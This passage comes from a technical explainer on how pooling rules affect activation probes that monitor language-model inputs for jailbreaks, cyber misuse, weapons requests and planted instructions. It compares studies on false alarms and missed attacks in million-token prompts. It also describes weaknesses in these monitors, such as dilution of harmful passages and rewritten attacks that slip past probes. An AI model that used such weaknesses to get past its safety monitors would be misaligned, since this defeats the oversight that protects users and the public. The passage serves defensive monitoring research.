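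One remedy is to replace the softmax with a hard maximum after training. Mohsenvand (2026) tried this in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, on a task based on the card game SET, where a network has to judge whether any two cards on the table complete a set with a third. Networks trained with 8 cards on the table were right 72.0% of the time with 364 cards. With the same weights, they were right 99.8% of the time when they used only the best-scoring pairs. They had learned to score the pairs correctly, and the soft average had caused most of the errors.

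A hard maximum doesn't help if the scores are wrong. Veličković and colleagues warn that it can reduce accuracy when the wrong item has the highest logit. Mohsenvand found errors of this kind in networks trained to pick the highest-priority item from a set. Scoring errors of a few thousandths of the priority range made no difference among 16 items but changed the answer among thousands. In a monitor, a hard maximum also brings back the false alarms that become more common as the context gets longer.

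Developers can instead train the probe on long texts, so it learns the larger gap. Kramár and colleagues found that this worked for an attention probe but made training 22 times as expensive. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in their processors' memory, so they had to keep moving data in and out.

### The exponential moving average

Another option is to average over only a few tokens at a time. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested this in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), as part of Anthropic's search for cheaper ways to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They trained linear probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were attempts to get information about building biological weapons.

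Their simplest probe averaged the activations over the whole prompt. It did worse on long inputs, which they attribute to dilution: the dangerous content may be a very small fraction of the text, so noise drowns out the signal. Their exponential moving average (EMA) probe is trained in the same way but scores prompts differently:

1. The probe gives each token a score sₜ between 0 and 1.
2. It keeps a running average that starts at 0. At each token, the new value is half the token's score plus half the previous value: EMAₜ = 0.5 sₜ + 0.5 EMAₜ₋₁.
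3. The prompt's final score is the highest value that the running average reaches.

The current token therefore has a weight of 50%, the one before it 25%, and the one before that 12.5%. Suppose harmless tokens score 0.1 and harmful ones 0.9. When a harmful passage begins, the running average rises from 0.1 to 0.5, then 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85. The average soon falls after the passage ends, but the probe has already recorded the peak. Harmless text before or after can't lower that peak, so the signal doesn't depend on n. A single harmless token that scores 0.9 by mistake would raise the average only to 0.5.

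Cunningham and colleagues tested on about 6,500 harmful prompts, including 2,500 written by people trying to break an earlier set of safeguards. They measured recall at FPRs from 0.1% to 10%, with extra emphasis on the low end. The EMA probe performed better than a separate classifier that used about 2% as much computation as the monitored model, but worse than one that used 9%. The mean probe performed worse than the smallest classifier tested, which used 0.6%. Each probe used about 0.1%, although these percentages are illustrative because the model's architecture is confidential.

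This is good evidence that the pooling rule matters, because the two probes had the same training. It is weaker evidence about length, because the overall results combine prompts of different lengths and don't show how much of the improvement came from long ones.

A third design, the suffix probe, did about as well as the EMA probe. It adds a question to the end of the prompt, asking whether the text contains harmful biological information, and scores only the final token, so it relies on the language model's attention to pick out the relevant passage. The suffix probe used about 3% as much computation as the monitored model, roughly 30 times as much as the EMA probe.

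The EMA probe also worked well as the first stage of a cascade. With the paper's largest classifier as the second stage, the cascade used less than a tenth of the compute needed to run that classifier on everything, without a significant loss of performance. However, the people who wrote the jailbreaks were attacking other classifiers, so someone who knew about the probe might find prompts that it reliably misses.

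### How much smoothing to use

The EMA probe takes a maximum, so its false alarms increase with length. In the idealised example, where the noise is independent and normally distributed and the EMA is applied to the raw scores, keeping a 1% FPR would require raising the threshold from about 2.6s above the harmless average at 2,000 tokens to 3.2s at 900,000. The running average over the harmful passage would settle around 4s at either length, so the probe would still catch nearly every such passage.

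Real scores may include more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, and a weight of 0.5 gives little protection against them because it reduces independent noise only as much as averaging three tokens would. More smoothing reduces the noise further, but it helps only while the window fits inside the harmful passage. With an average over w tokens, z is then D√w/s, which grows with w. Once the window is longer than the passage, z is kD/(s√w), which falls as w grows because the extra tokens dilute the harmful scores.

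Later work at Anthropic found a similar pattern. The probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* were trained using a rolling average, which worked best with windows of about 16 tokens and worse with no smoothing or much longer windows. In use, these probes switch to an EMA, which stores one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores. The tests cut off exchanges at 20,000 tokens, so they don't show whether the same amount of smoothing suits much longer ones.

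*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) argues that probes trained with maximum-like pooling still react too strongly to isolated technical terms, which raises false alarms in harmless expert discussions. The paper's probe is instead trained on the average of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows. In use, it applies an exponential moving average (EMA) with a weight of 0.1, which reduces independent noise about as much as averaging 19 tokens would.

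On tests about chemical weapons, this change in pooling improved a measure of recall at low false positive rates from 78.9% to 81.0% on Llama 3.1, from 73.5% to 75.5% on Qwen3 and from 76.4% to 77.6% on Gemma 2. These gains are small, and the Llama result had a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Extra harmless text can't dilute the average of the top eight windows, because the average always includes exactly eight. The windows also overlap almost completely, so a harmful passage of 23 tokens can fill all eight.

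## What happened when pooling rules were tested on million-token prompts?

Anthropic's probe tests either mixed prompts of different lengths or stopped at 20,000 tokens. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. The probes had to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models. This is hard because harmful requests closely resemble defensive security work and somewhat resemble ordinary programming. For example, a harmless question about how a past breach worked shares much of its vocabulary with a request to carry out a breach.

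### Short training prompts and long test prompts

The training set had 3,175 prompts: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts, and 41 conversations in which an attack emerges over several turns. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on a separate set of validation prompts, which were also short.

They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of the error rates on the same validation prompts. The paper's formula counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, but the published test errors fit a ratio of 25 to 1. Either ratio favours a high threshold.

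The researchers built long harmless prompts from real programming requests. They had Gemini recall public code repositories on related subjects, then added the code before or after the request until the prompt neared Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. They made the long attacks in a similar way from harmful requests, which they placed at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository. The paper lists 812 long harmless prompts, and nearly all its published miss rates match a whole number of missed attacks out of 231.

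The long harmless prompts contain requests from the short harmless test set, so comparing a probe's false alarms on the two sets mostly isolates the effect of the added code.

### The pooling rules

Two of the rules use a linear probe. One takes the mean of all token scores, and the other, the EMA rule of Cunningham and colleagues, takes the peak of a running average. The original EMA probe averaged scores between 0 and 1, but Kramár and colleagues average raw scores, which have no upper limit. One extreme token can therefore have more influence.

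The other probes first pass each token's activations through a small neural network, which outputs yⱼ for token j. These probes have several heads, usually ten, and each head h learns its own list of numbers, v_h, for scoring tokens. In an attention probe, each head also learns a list q_h for weighting tokens. The head averages its scores v_h·yⱼ across tokens, with weights proportional to e^(q_h·yⱼ), and the probe adds up the heads' averages.

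MultiMax, a rule that the study introduced, drops the weights and uses each head's highest score:

f = maxⱼ(v₁·yⱼ) + … + maxⱼ(v_H·yⱼ).

Each head can find its highest score at a different token.

The rule that the researchers eventually selected builds on the maximum of rolling means, which McKenzie and colleagues had introduced to probing. It uses windows of ten tokens and an attention-weighted average inside each one. For one head, the average for the window ending at token t is

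m_t = Σ e^(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σ e^(q·yⱼ),

where both sums cover only those ten tokens. The final score is the highest m_t.

The table gives the results on short and long prompts. The short and long attacks come from different requests, so the two FNR columns are less comparable than the two FPR columns.

| Pooling rule | FPR, short | FPR, long | FNR, short | FNR, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
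| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| Linear, EMA with maximum | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| MultiMax, 10 heads | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
| Maximum of rolling attention-weighted means | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% |

### The averages missed almost everything

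Because of dilution, the mean-pooled probe flagged only 2 of the 231 long attacks (0.9%). It flagged 0.5% of the harmless prompts, so its verdict barely depended on whether an attack was present. The paper doesn't report an AUC for long prompts, so it is unclear how much a threshold chosen for that length would help.

The attention probe caught 28 of the 231, so its learned weights helped somewhat. But it learned them on short prompts, and such weights spread out too much on long ones. It flagged none of the 812 harmless prompts, so an operator would have some room to lower its threshold for long inputs.

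The paper's explanation of this result is confusing. When Kramár and colleagues introduce MultiMax, they write that softmax weighting "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts", which would mean too many false alarms. But their results show no false alarms and 88% of attacks missed. An appendix repeats the experiment with a different weighting of errors, and there the attention probe has a false positive rate of 0.00% and a false negative rate of 92.21%. The passage introducing MultiMax also gives dilution as the reason for using it, which does fit the results, so the remark about overtriggering is probably a mistake.

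### The maxima raised false alarms

The EMA probe's FPR rose from 1.01% on short harmless prompts to 13.55% on long ones. By the compounding formula, about 14 independent short prompts would produce the same increase, but the long prompts would be about 90 times longer than the short ones even if the short ones were 10,000 tokens each.

False alarms therefore compound much more slowly than they would if every stretch of text were independent. One likely reason is that each prompt's padding comes from a few repositories on related subjects, so alarms cluster in certain prompts. Another is that each prompt has only one user request, the part most likely to resemble the attacks in the training set.

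Besides its problem with length, the EMA probe flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, while the mean-pooled probe flagged 8%. Training for both rules rewards a good average over the whole prompt, so it does little to prevent brief peaks on harmless technical terms, and the EMA rule scores a prompt by those peaks.

MultiMax with 20 heads caught every long attack, but it also flagged 667 of the 812 harmless prompts, so its perfect recall is of little use. MultiMax adds together each head's maximum score, which makes false alarms more likely in long text. For example, one head might respond to the names of hacking techniques and another to commands that delete files. A large repository may contain both, hundreds of thousands of tokens apart, and MultiMax would add the two scores as if they were related.

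The effect grows with the number of heads. If a head's scores were independent and normally distributed, its highest score would be about 3.4 standard deviations above average in a 2,000-token text and 4.8 in a 900,000-token text. Summing 20 heads turns that difference of about 1.4 into 28, while the threshold stays the same. Real scores are neither independent nor exactly normal, but MultiMax's long-prompt FPR did rise with more heads, from 7.76% with 10 to 82.14% with 20. The size of that increase is less reliable than its direction, because MultiMax results varied a lot with the random starting point.

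The long-prompt FPR also depended on how the probes were trained. When the study applied the MultiMax rule to three sets of ten-head probes, the FPR was 43.97% for those trained with ordinary attention, 7.76% for those trained with MultiMax, and 1.85% for those trained with rolling averages. Training with ordinary attention doesn't penalize a probe for giving a harmless token a high score if the probe also gives that token very little weight. MultiMax discards the weights and keeps the scores, which probably explains most of the false alarms from the attention-trained probes.

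### Averaging ten tokens at a time

The maximum of rolling means largely avoids both problems. Each token shares weight with only nine others, however long the prompt is. To get half the weight in its window, a single harmful token needs a logit only 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9) higher than its neighbours', compared with 13.7 for ordinary attention over 900,000 tokens.

The averaging also softens isolated peaks, although a single token with a high enough weight can still dominate its window. The false positive rate rose only from 0.7% on short prompts to 1.23% on long ones, which is less than the chance of at least one false positive across two independent short prompts. The probe missed 7 of the 231 long attacks.

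These counts are small. If the prompts are treated as independent, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.7% to 2.3% for the FPR and 1.5% to 6.1% for the FNR. These intervals are narrow enough to distinguish this rule from the mean, plain attention and the EMA, but not from its closest competitors. For example, MultiMax applied to the same kind of probe had an FPR of 1.85% and an FNR of 1.73%.

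The rules based on a maximum missed a smaller share of long attacks than of short ones, even though padding can't make a request more harmful. Padding does cause extra false alarms, which can turn some misses into detections, but for the rolling probe that would account for only about one attack in a hundred. The requests in the long set may simply have been easier to recognise.

The padding itself may also have looked suspicious. For the harmless prompts, the researchers chose repositories related to the request. If they did the same for the attacks, some of the added code may have come from hacking tools, and a monitor might have flagged that code rather than the request. The mean-pooled probe's failure suggests that the code did not look suspicious on average, but a single suspicious passage can be enough to trigger a max-pooled probe. Running the probes on the same padding without the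 request would show whether the padding alone triggers them.

### Training on long prompts

Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe without any change to its pooling rule. Its FNR on long attacks fell from 87.88% to 1.34%, with an FPR of 1.17%. The test set was probably slightly different from the one used for the other probes, since 1.34% and 1.17% don't correspond to whole numbers out of 231 and 812, but the improvement is far too large for that to matter.

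Kramár and colleagues still preferred to train on short prompts because training on long ones costs 22 times as much. The extra cost comes mostly from moving data that doesn't fit in the processors' memory. If a layer produces 5,000 two-byte numbers per token, a single million-token prompt takes up 10 gigabytes. All 3,175 short training prompts together would take up about 32 gigabytes if they averaged 1,000 tokens.

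The extra computation matters most to developers who want to try many designs. The study used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. The search began with an attention probe and tested about 2,500 designs. If each design had taken 22 times as much computation, the search would have used as much as training 55,000 designs on short prompts.

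Early in the search, AlphaEvolve rediscovered MultiMax and added learned weights for combining the heads. The final design also uses each head's lowest score, gates that scale the scores, and penalties that discourage large or redundant weights. On long prompts it had a false positive rate of 1.72% and a false negative rate of 4.76%. Its overall test error was 2.53%, compared with 2.64% for the rolling probe and 2.38% for the attention probe trained on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues found no significant difference between the AlphaEvolve design and the rolling probe.

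The paper describes the AlphaEvolve probe as trained only on short prompts. That is true of its weights, but according to an appendix, AlphaEvolve used some long prompts when it scored candidate designs. The probe is therefore weaker evidence that developers can build a probe that handles long prompts without using any during development.

The search produced little improvement when length wasn't an issue. On public classification tasks with another model, Google's Gemma 2, the final design and a plain attention probe both had a median AUC of 0.983.

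### How much depends on the threshold

Each row of the table shows results at a single threshold, and no probe had its threshold reset for long prompts, except perhaps the one trained on them. The study also includes a second set of results where a missed attack counts a fifth as much. The researchers used that weighting first but abandoned it because the miss rates were extremely high.

| Pooling rule | FPR, long | FNR, long |
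|---|---|---|
| Linear, EMA with maximum | 4.19% | 4.76% |
| MultiMax, 10 heads | 3.33% | 3.90% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 23.40% | 0.87% |
| Maximum of rolling attention-weighted means | 0.37% | 9.96% |
| AlphaEvolve, final design | 0.25% | 30.30% |

The rolling probe's original results, 1.23% and 3.03%, are both better than the EMA's and ten-head MultiMax's results here, so a stricter threshold doesn't close the gap. But the strongest designs' miss rates can rise sharply. The rolling probe's more than tripled and the AlphaEvolve design's rose sixfold, although selecting different versions of each probe may explain part of the change.

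A single overall error rate can hide how often a probe misses long attacks. In the main results, the attention probe that missed 88% of long attacks had a test error of 3.53%. Ten-head MultiMax missed only one long attack in 231 but had a test error of 5.35%, because the metric heavily penalises its false alarms. An operator able to check more flags would prefer MultiMax.

### Evidence from other tests

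A smaller experiment confirms that averaging can hide a passage even in a much shorter text. In *Speculative Probing*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) inserted personal information into half of a set of documents, cut them all to 2,048 tokens, and trained probes to tell which documents had the insertion. A mean-pooled probe was right 72% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, and a MultiMax probe was right every time.

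The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the mean-pooled probe used the model's last layer and MultiMax used a middle one. The test also had only 100 documents, all the same length as the training documents. It therefore supports the dilution explanation but can't show whether MultiMax's false alarm rate stays low on longer text.

Better evidence on false alarms comes from Reflection AI, which trained probes to detect cyber misuse of its own model, Beam. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained the probes on 52,387 conversations with a median length of 18,600 tokens and a maximum of 221,000. They set thresholds so that at most 5% of harmless conversations in the validation set would raise an alarm at any point. This counts every chance of a false alarm in a long conversation, which a threshold chosen on short prompts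 can't do.

They then tested the probes on 3,217 harmless coding sessions of up to 1.02 million tokens. A recurrent probe, which updates a fixed-size memory at each token, flagged 0.56% of the sessions. A probe that scored each token's activations separately flagged 0.65%, and an attention probe flagged 1.62%. All three used the maximum score over the session, so taking a maximum doesn't have to produce as many false alarms as 20-head MultiMax did.

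The attention probe did worst here, but the one in the Gemini study raised no false alarms. This may be partly because the two studies used their probes differently. Kramár and colleagues scored each prompt once, using an average over the whole prompt, while Alfano and colleagues recomputed the average after every token and flagged the session if it ever crossed the threshold. Early in a session, the average covers few tokens, so a single odd phrase affects it more.

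The low rates are also partly due to the subject matter. The validation conversations included a lot of difficult security work, so a threshold that flags 5% of them should flag far fewer ordinary coding sessions. Because these sessions contained no attacks, we can't calculate a miss rate from them to compare with the Gemini study's. Reflection's synthetic conversations did contain attacks, and detection got worse as the amount of preceding text grew, but only 29 of these conversations had more than 128,000 tokens of preceding text.

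Both studies of long inputs cover only cyber misuse, so they don't show how these rules would perform on other kinds of harm. Making a monitor work on long inputs also does little to stop an attacker who rewords a request. When Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite short attacks as stories, the rolling probe missed 42% of them and the plain attention probe missed 43%. They conclude that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

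## Which pooling rule suits which kind of harmful content?

On Gemini's million-token prompts, averaging the scores missed most attacks, while taking the maximum caught nearly all of them. But each attack was a single request inside a large amount of harmless code. Other harmful content may produce a different pattern of scores. If one person slowly manipulates another over a long conversation, perhaps no single sentence scores high, but nearly every sentence scores slightly higher than usual.

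Two invented cases show how much the pattern matters. As before, s is the standard deviation of a harmless token's score, and the scores are independent and normally distributed.

The first case is the longest text from the dilution example, where 200 of the 900,000 tokens score 4s higher than usual. At a 1% FPR, the mean catches only 7% of such texts. The maximum needs a threshold of 5.6s for the same FPR. Each harmful token has about a 5.6% chance of exceeding that threshold, so at least one of the 200 almost certainly will.

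In the second case, all 10,000 tokens in a text score 0.1s higher than usual. The standard error of the mean is 0.01s, so the mean is 10 standard errors above its usual value, and a threshold on it catches practically every such text. The maximum also rises by only 0.1s, from a typical value of about 3.9s. At a 1% FPR, a threshold on the maximum catches 1.6% of the harmful texts, hardly better than chance.

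Variance shared across a whole document would again weaken mean pooling. If this shared variance made up 1% of the total, the gap would shrink from 10 standard errors to 1.0, and recall would fall to about 9%.

### Counting the scores above a cutoff

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, studied the cases between these extremes. Their model has n independent scores with a standard deviation of 1, and a small fraction of the scores come from a distribution shifted upwards by μ. They describe how rare the shifted scores are with β, and how strong they are with r:

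number of shifted scores = n^(1−β)  and  μ = √(2r ln n).

A larger β means fewer shifted scores. When r is 1, μ is about as high as the top score among n harmless ones. For β between 1/2 and 1, the detection boundary is

ρ*(β) = β − 1/2  if β ≤ 3/4,

ρ*(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))²  if β > 3/4.

As n grows, the error rates of the best possible test approach zero if r is above this boundary, and every test becomes no better than guessing if r is below it. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) gives the same boundary in a rearranged form and attributes it to Ingster and then, independently, to Jin.

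The boundary for the maximum is (1 − √(1 − β))² for every β. The maximum matches the best possible test only when β is at least 3/4, meaning that at most about n^(1/4) scores are shifted. The sum and the mean fail throughout the range, because when far fewer than √n scores are shifted, the total changes little compared with its noise. For 900,000 tokens, n^(1/4) is about 31 and √n is about 949. As a rough guide, the maximum is as good as any rule for up to 31 scattered harmful tokens, and the mean starts to be useful at around 949. Between those numbers, another rule can outperform both.

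That rule is higher criticism, an idea that Donoho and Jin took from the statistician John Tukey. Tukey's example was a researcher who runs 250 tests and is pleased to find 11 significant at the 5% level, although chance alone would produce 12.5. Applied to a monitor, the method works like this:

1. For each token, find the share of harmless tokens that score at least as high. This is the token's p-value.
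2. Pick a level α and count the fraction of tokens with p-values of α or less. In harmless text, this fraction should be about α.
3. Express the excess in standard deviations: HC(α) = √n (fraction − α) / √(α(1 − α)).
4. Repeat this for every α up to a limit such as 1/2, and keep the largest result.

Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the detection boundary, even when the number of shifted scores and the size of the shift are unknown. In one of their simulations, 1,000 of a million scores were shifted by 2.04. At a 1% false positive rate, the mean would catch 39% of such sets, the maximum 17%, and higher criticism roughly three-quarters. Higher criticism does better because it measures the excess of scores above a cutoff. About 337 in a million harmless scores exceed 3.4, and the shifted scores add about 87 more. That is an excess of 4.7 standard deviations,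 above the roughly 4.0 needed to flag a set at that false positive rate.

That threshold hardly depends on length. In the simulations in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015), it was 3.95 for 1,000 scores and 3.99 for 125,000. (These figures are for a version that ignores p-values below 1/n, because the smallest p-values cause most of the false alarms.) Over the same range, the threshold for a plain maximum would have to rise from 4.3 to 5.2 standard deviations.

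Higher criticism has serious drawbacks for a monitor, though. It needs an accurate record of how often harmless tokens reach each score. In the million-score example, if harmless tokens in a new subject area exceeded 3.4 just 25% more often than the monitor assumed, the excess would be 4.6 standard deviations and most harmless documents would set off an alarm. Donoho and Jin's review also cites work by Hall and Jin showing that the method can perform poorly when scores are strongly correlated, as neighbouring tokens' scores often are.

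The boundary also describes the limit as n grows, and n may have to be very large before it applies. With β at 1/2 and r at 0.05, detection is possible in theory, but in the 2004 paper's calculations, even with ten billion scores, the expected signal is below the level that chance alone reaches.

### Harmful tokens that sit together

Higher criticism, the mean and the maximum don't depend on the order of the token scores. But a planted instruction is normally one continuous passage, and a rule that uses this fact can detect much weaker signals.

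The table shows how far the scores of 200 harmful tokens among 900,000 must be shifted for each rule to catch half of such texts at a 1% false positive rate. The figures are approximate and assume independent, normally distributed noise.

| Rule | Shift needed, tokens adjacent | Shift needed, tokens scattered |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 11s | 11s |
| Maximum | 2.9s | 2.9s |
| Higher criticism | 2.7s | 2.7s |
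| Highest 16-token mean | 0.9s | 9s |
| Highest 200-token mean | 0.4s | 20s |

Higher criticism improves only slightly on the maximum here, while a rolling mean of the right length needs about a seventh of the shift that the maximum needs. Correlation between neighbouring scores reduces this advantage. At a correlation of 0.9, the 200-token mean would need a shift of about 1.6s. Rolling means do much worse than the maximum if the harmful tokens are scattered through the text.

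In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues combine their 16-token rolling mean, which they call a sliding-window mean, with a weighted loss function. (A loss function is the measure of error that training tries to reduce.) Training labels apply to whole conversations, but the probe has to give a verdict at every token. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless question, and only one later turns harmful. If every position counted equally, training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 on the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each position t by

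w_t = e^(z̄_t) / Σ e^(z̄_u),

where z̄_t is the mean score of the window ending at t, and the sum covers all the windows. Positions that look harmless get almost no weight, so the probe can score the opening as harmless without a penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation gets a large weight. In their tests, the window and the weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and the combination worked best.

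Another rule that uses order is the longest run of flagged tokens. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a detector called Rennervate. The detector scores each token of a retrieved text, averages the scores over five neighbouring tokens, and labels each position as injected or clean. It flags the text if it labels more than five positions in a row as injected. One extreme token can affect only five of the averages, so it can't produce the required six in a row by itself.

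On 5,000 injected and 5,000 harmless texts, Rennervate had an FPR between 0.46% and 2.42% and an FNR between 0.30% and 1.82%, depending on which of five language models it was protecting. Its accuracy varied more on types of task not in its training data, falling to 80.2% in the worst case.

How well a run rule works depends on how reliably the detector labels individual tokens. The figures here ignore the smoothing and assume that errors are independent. If the detector labels 90% of harmful tokens correctly, a 20-token injection has a 97% chance of containing six flagged tokens in a row. If it labels only 50% correctly, the chance is 12%, even though ten flagged tokens out of 20 would be strong evidence. False alarms also depend heavily on label accuracy. In a text of 900,000 harmless tokens, a 1% error rate would almost never produce a run of six false flags, but a 10% error rate would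 do so more than half the time.

### Noisy-OR, log-sum-exp and the top-K mean

Several other rules fall between the mean and the maximum. The first, noisy-OR, treats each window's score as the probability that the window is harmful and calculates the probability that at least one of them is:

s = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − s_K).

Log-sum-exp takes the exponential of each score, adds the results and then takes the logarithm. A setting T, called the temperature, controls how much the highest scores dominate:

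s = T ln(e^(s₁/T) + … + e^(s_K/T)).

A second version divides the sum by the number of windows before taking the logarithm. It approaches the maximum when T is close to zero and the mean when T is large. The top-K mean simply averages the K highest scores. (K here is a number the developer chooses, not the number of windows.)

The next table applies these rules to the earlier example, in which harmless windows score 0.04 and the window with the planted instruction scores 0.92. It also includes a longer document with 398 windows. The threshold is 0.5.

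| Rule | 20 windows, all harmless | 20 windows, one harmful | 398 windows, all harmless | 398 windows, one harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy-OR | 0.56 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Log-sum-exp, T = 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Log-sum-exp with division, T = 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Top-8 mean | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

Noisy-OR flags the harmless report because twenty scores of 0.04 combine to give a 56% chance that at least one window is harmful. That would be correct if the scores were accurate, independent probabilities, but a score of 0.04 on ordinary text usually doesn't mean that one in 25 such windows is harmful.

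Log-sum-exp fails more gradually. Without the division, the score of uniformly harmless text rises by T ln K for K windows, which is enough to flag the longer harmless document. The division removes this increase but lowers the score from a single harmful window by up to the same amount, which is enough to miss the instruction in the longer document. Lowering T reduces both effects, but it also makes the rule behave more like a maximum and so more prone to false alarms from isolated high scores.

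The top-8 mean doesn't depend on length in this example, but it misses the instruction in both documents because seven of the eight windows it averages are harmless. Heavily overlapping windows would avoid this, so the right K depends on the stride as well as on the length of the harmful passages.

### High-stakes conversations and weapons requests

Tests on real classification tasks seem to conflict. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, in which a mistake by the AI could cause real harm. They trained on about 8,000 synthetic conversations and removed those that a simple word-counting classifier could most easily identify. On six other datasets, including medical transcripts and discussions of mental health, the plain mean and the two weighted averages did better than the maximum, the last token and the maximum of rolling means. McKenzie and colleagues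 suggest that the three weaker rules rely on a few strong activations and miss the broader context needed to judge the stakes.

However, their favoured averages also had trouble with isolated evidence. When the researchers tried to fool the probes, the sentence "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit" set off a false alarm. One word can make up a large part of any average in a sentence that short. The probes also had difficulty when high-stakes content appeared within harmless material.

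He and colleagues, who train their probe on the mean of the eight highest-scoring windows, tested probes on requests about biological and chemical weapons and on the same high-stakes collections. The table shows the recall of their Llama 3.1 probes, averaged across FPRs from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale and over the test sets in each group. The weapons conversations averaged about 3,000 tokens and the high-stakes ones about 300.

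| Training rule | Chemical weapons | High-stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 55.7% | 67.1% |
| Average weighted by the scores (softmax) | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Average with learned weights (attention) | 75.1% | 69.7% |
| Maximum of rolling attention-weighted means | 70.2% | 62.8% |
| Sliding-window mean with weighted loss | 78.9% | 65.9% |
| Top-8 windows with variance penalty | 81.7% | 66.5% |

On the high-stakes collections, the three rules that average over the whole text beat the three that use windows, a result consistent with McKenzie and colleagues. On chemical weapons, the plain mean was the worst of the six rules, and the two best were window rules. The paper reports that the top-8 probe was at most 1.4 points behind the best alternative on the high-stakes collections, but averaging its results for individual collections gives a larger gap of 2.4 to 4.4 points, depending on the language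 model.

Length alone could produce this reversal. Suppose each text contains a 30-token passage shifted by 4s. In a 300-token text, the mean would be 6.9 standard errors above normal, and any sensible rule would catch it. In a 3,000-token text, the mean would be only 2.2 standard errors above normal, and recall at a 1% FPR would be 44%.

How the evidence is spread through a text probably matters too. In a medical transcript, nearly every line may bear on whether the situation is serious. On the MT Samples collection of medical transcripts, the mean beat the top-8 probe by 9 to 12 points on all three language models. On a collection of tool-use conversations, however, the top-8 probe beat the mean with two of the three models. He and colleagues suggest another reason for the weaker results on high-stakes text: its labels follow a looser definition than the expert-informed rules for weapons.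 Because length, subject and labelling all change together, the comparison can't separate their effects. A fairer test would be to add harmless text to the short conversations and check whether the ranking changes.

### Isolated technical terms

He and colleagues' most striking result is on biological weapons, where they report a 35.55% improvement in recall over the sliding-window probe at a 1% false positive rate. This figure is probably in percentage points, because the 16.80% improvement reported next to it is the difference between 82.15% and 65.35% on the logarithmic measure.

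They attribute the improvement to fewer false alarms on isolated keywords. For example, the sliding-window probe flagged a novelist who mentioned "Neo-Ebola" when asking for believable names for fictional diseases, but the top-8 probe didn't. Cunningham and colleagues had also found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate classifiers did.

Results on the individual test sets support this explanation, because the new rule helped most where harmless text was full of words that also appear in harmful requests. In one set, the harmless examples are ordinary chats. In the other, Bio-Conv, the harmful and harmless conversations are all about biology and share many technical terms. With probes on Gemma 2, the improvement was about 1 point on the first set and, judging by the averages, about 27 points on Bio-Conv. For Qwen3, it was 7 and 32 points.

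Conversation length can't fully explain the size of the improvement. Conversations about chemical weapons are about as long as those about biological weapons, according to the paper's overall average, but the improvement for chemical weapons was only 2 to 3 points. The kind of harmless text can matter more than its length.

Even so, it is unclear why the eight-window rule works. He and colleagues say it requires several windows to support a verdict together. But their 16-token windows start one token apart, so a single extreme token falls in 16 of them and can fill all eight places. The rule may help mainly by spreading the training signal over more tokens. The softmax-weighted average, which a few high scores can dominate, reached 73.1% on Bio-Conv with Gemma 2, almost the same as the top-8 probe's 74.0%. The maximum of rolling attention-weighted means, which worked well on million-token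 coding prompts, reached only 19.6% with Llama 3.1, compared with 68.3% for the top-8 probe.

Part of the improvement comes from the variance penalty, which discourages uneven probe scores on harmless training text. On biological weapons with Llama 3.1, pooling alone accounted for 13.5 of the 16.8 points and the penalty for the rest. Using eight windows worked better than using four or sixteen.

To test the keyword explanation, the researchers wrote 448 clearly innocent prompts, such as crossword clues and spelling corrections, containing terms associated with biological weapons. Every probe did worse on these prompts. The top-8 probe's AUC was 1.5 points higher than the sliding-window probe's on Llama 3.1 and 2.7 points higher on Qwen3, about two to four times its lead on the ordinary biology tests, but another method did better on each model. The top-8 probe also flagged players asking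 for advice about Plague Inc., a game about spreading a disease. He and colleagues found that its performance still deteriorates in long professional conversations full of technical terms. Harmless evidence is spread out in those conversations too, so requiring more of it doesn't help.

### Finding a passkey in a long document

Document retrieval offers a similar comparison. A search system typically represents each document as a vector, a long list of numbers, and compares it with a vector for the query. In *Lost in a Single Vector*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) split documents into 1,024-token chunks, computed a vector for each chunk and combined these into one vector per document. The table shows their results with the Dream model. The first two rows give the percentage of searches that ranked the right document first, and the others use a standard 100-point measure of ranking quality.

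| Task | No splitting | Mean of chunks | Maximum of chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
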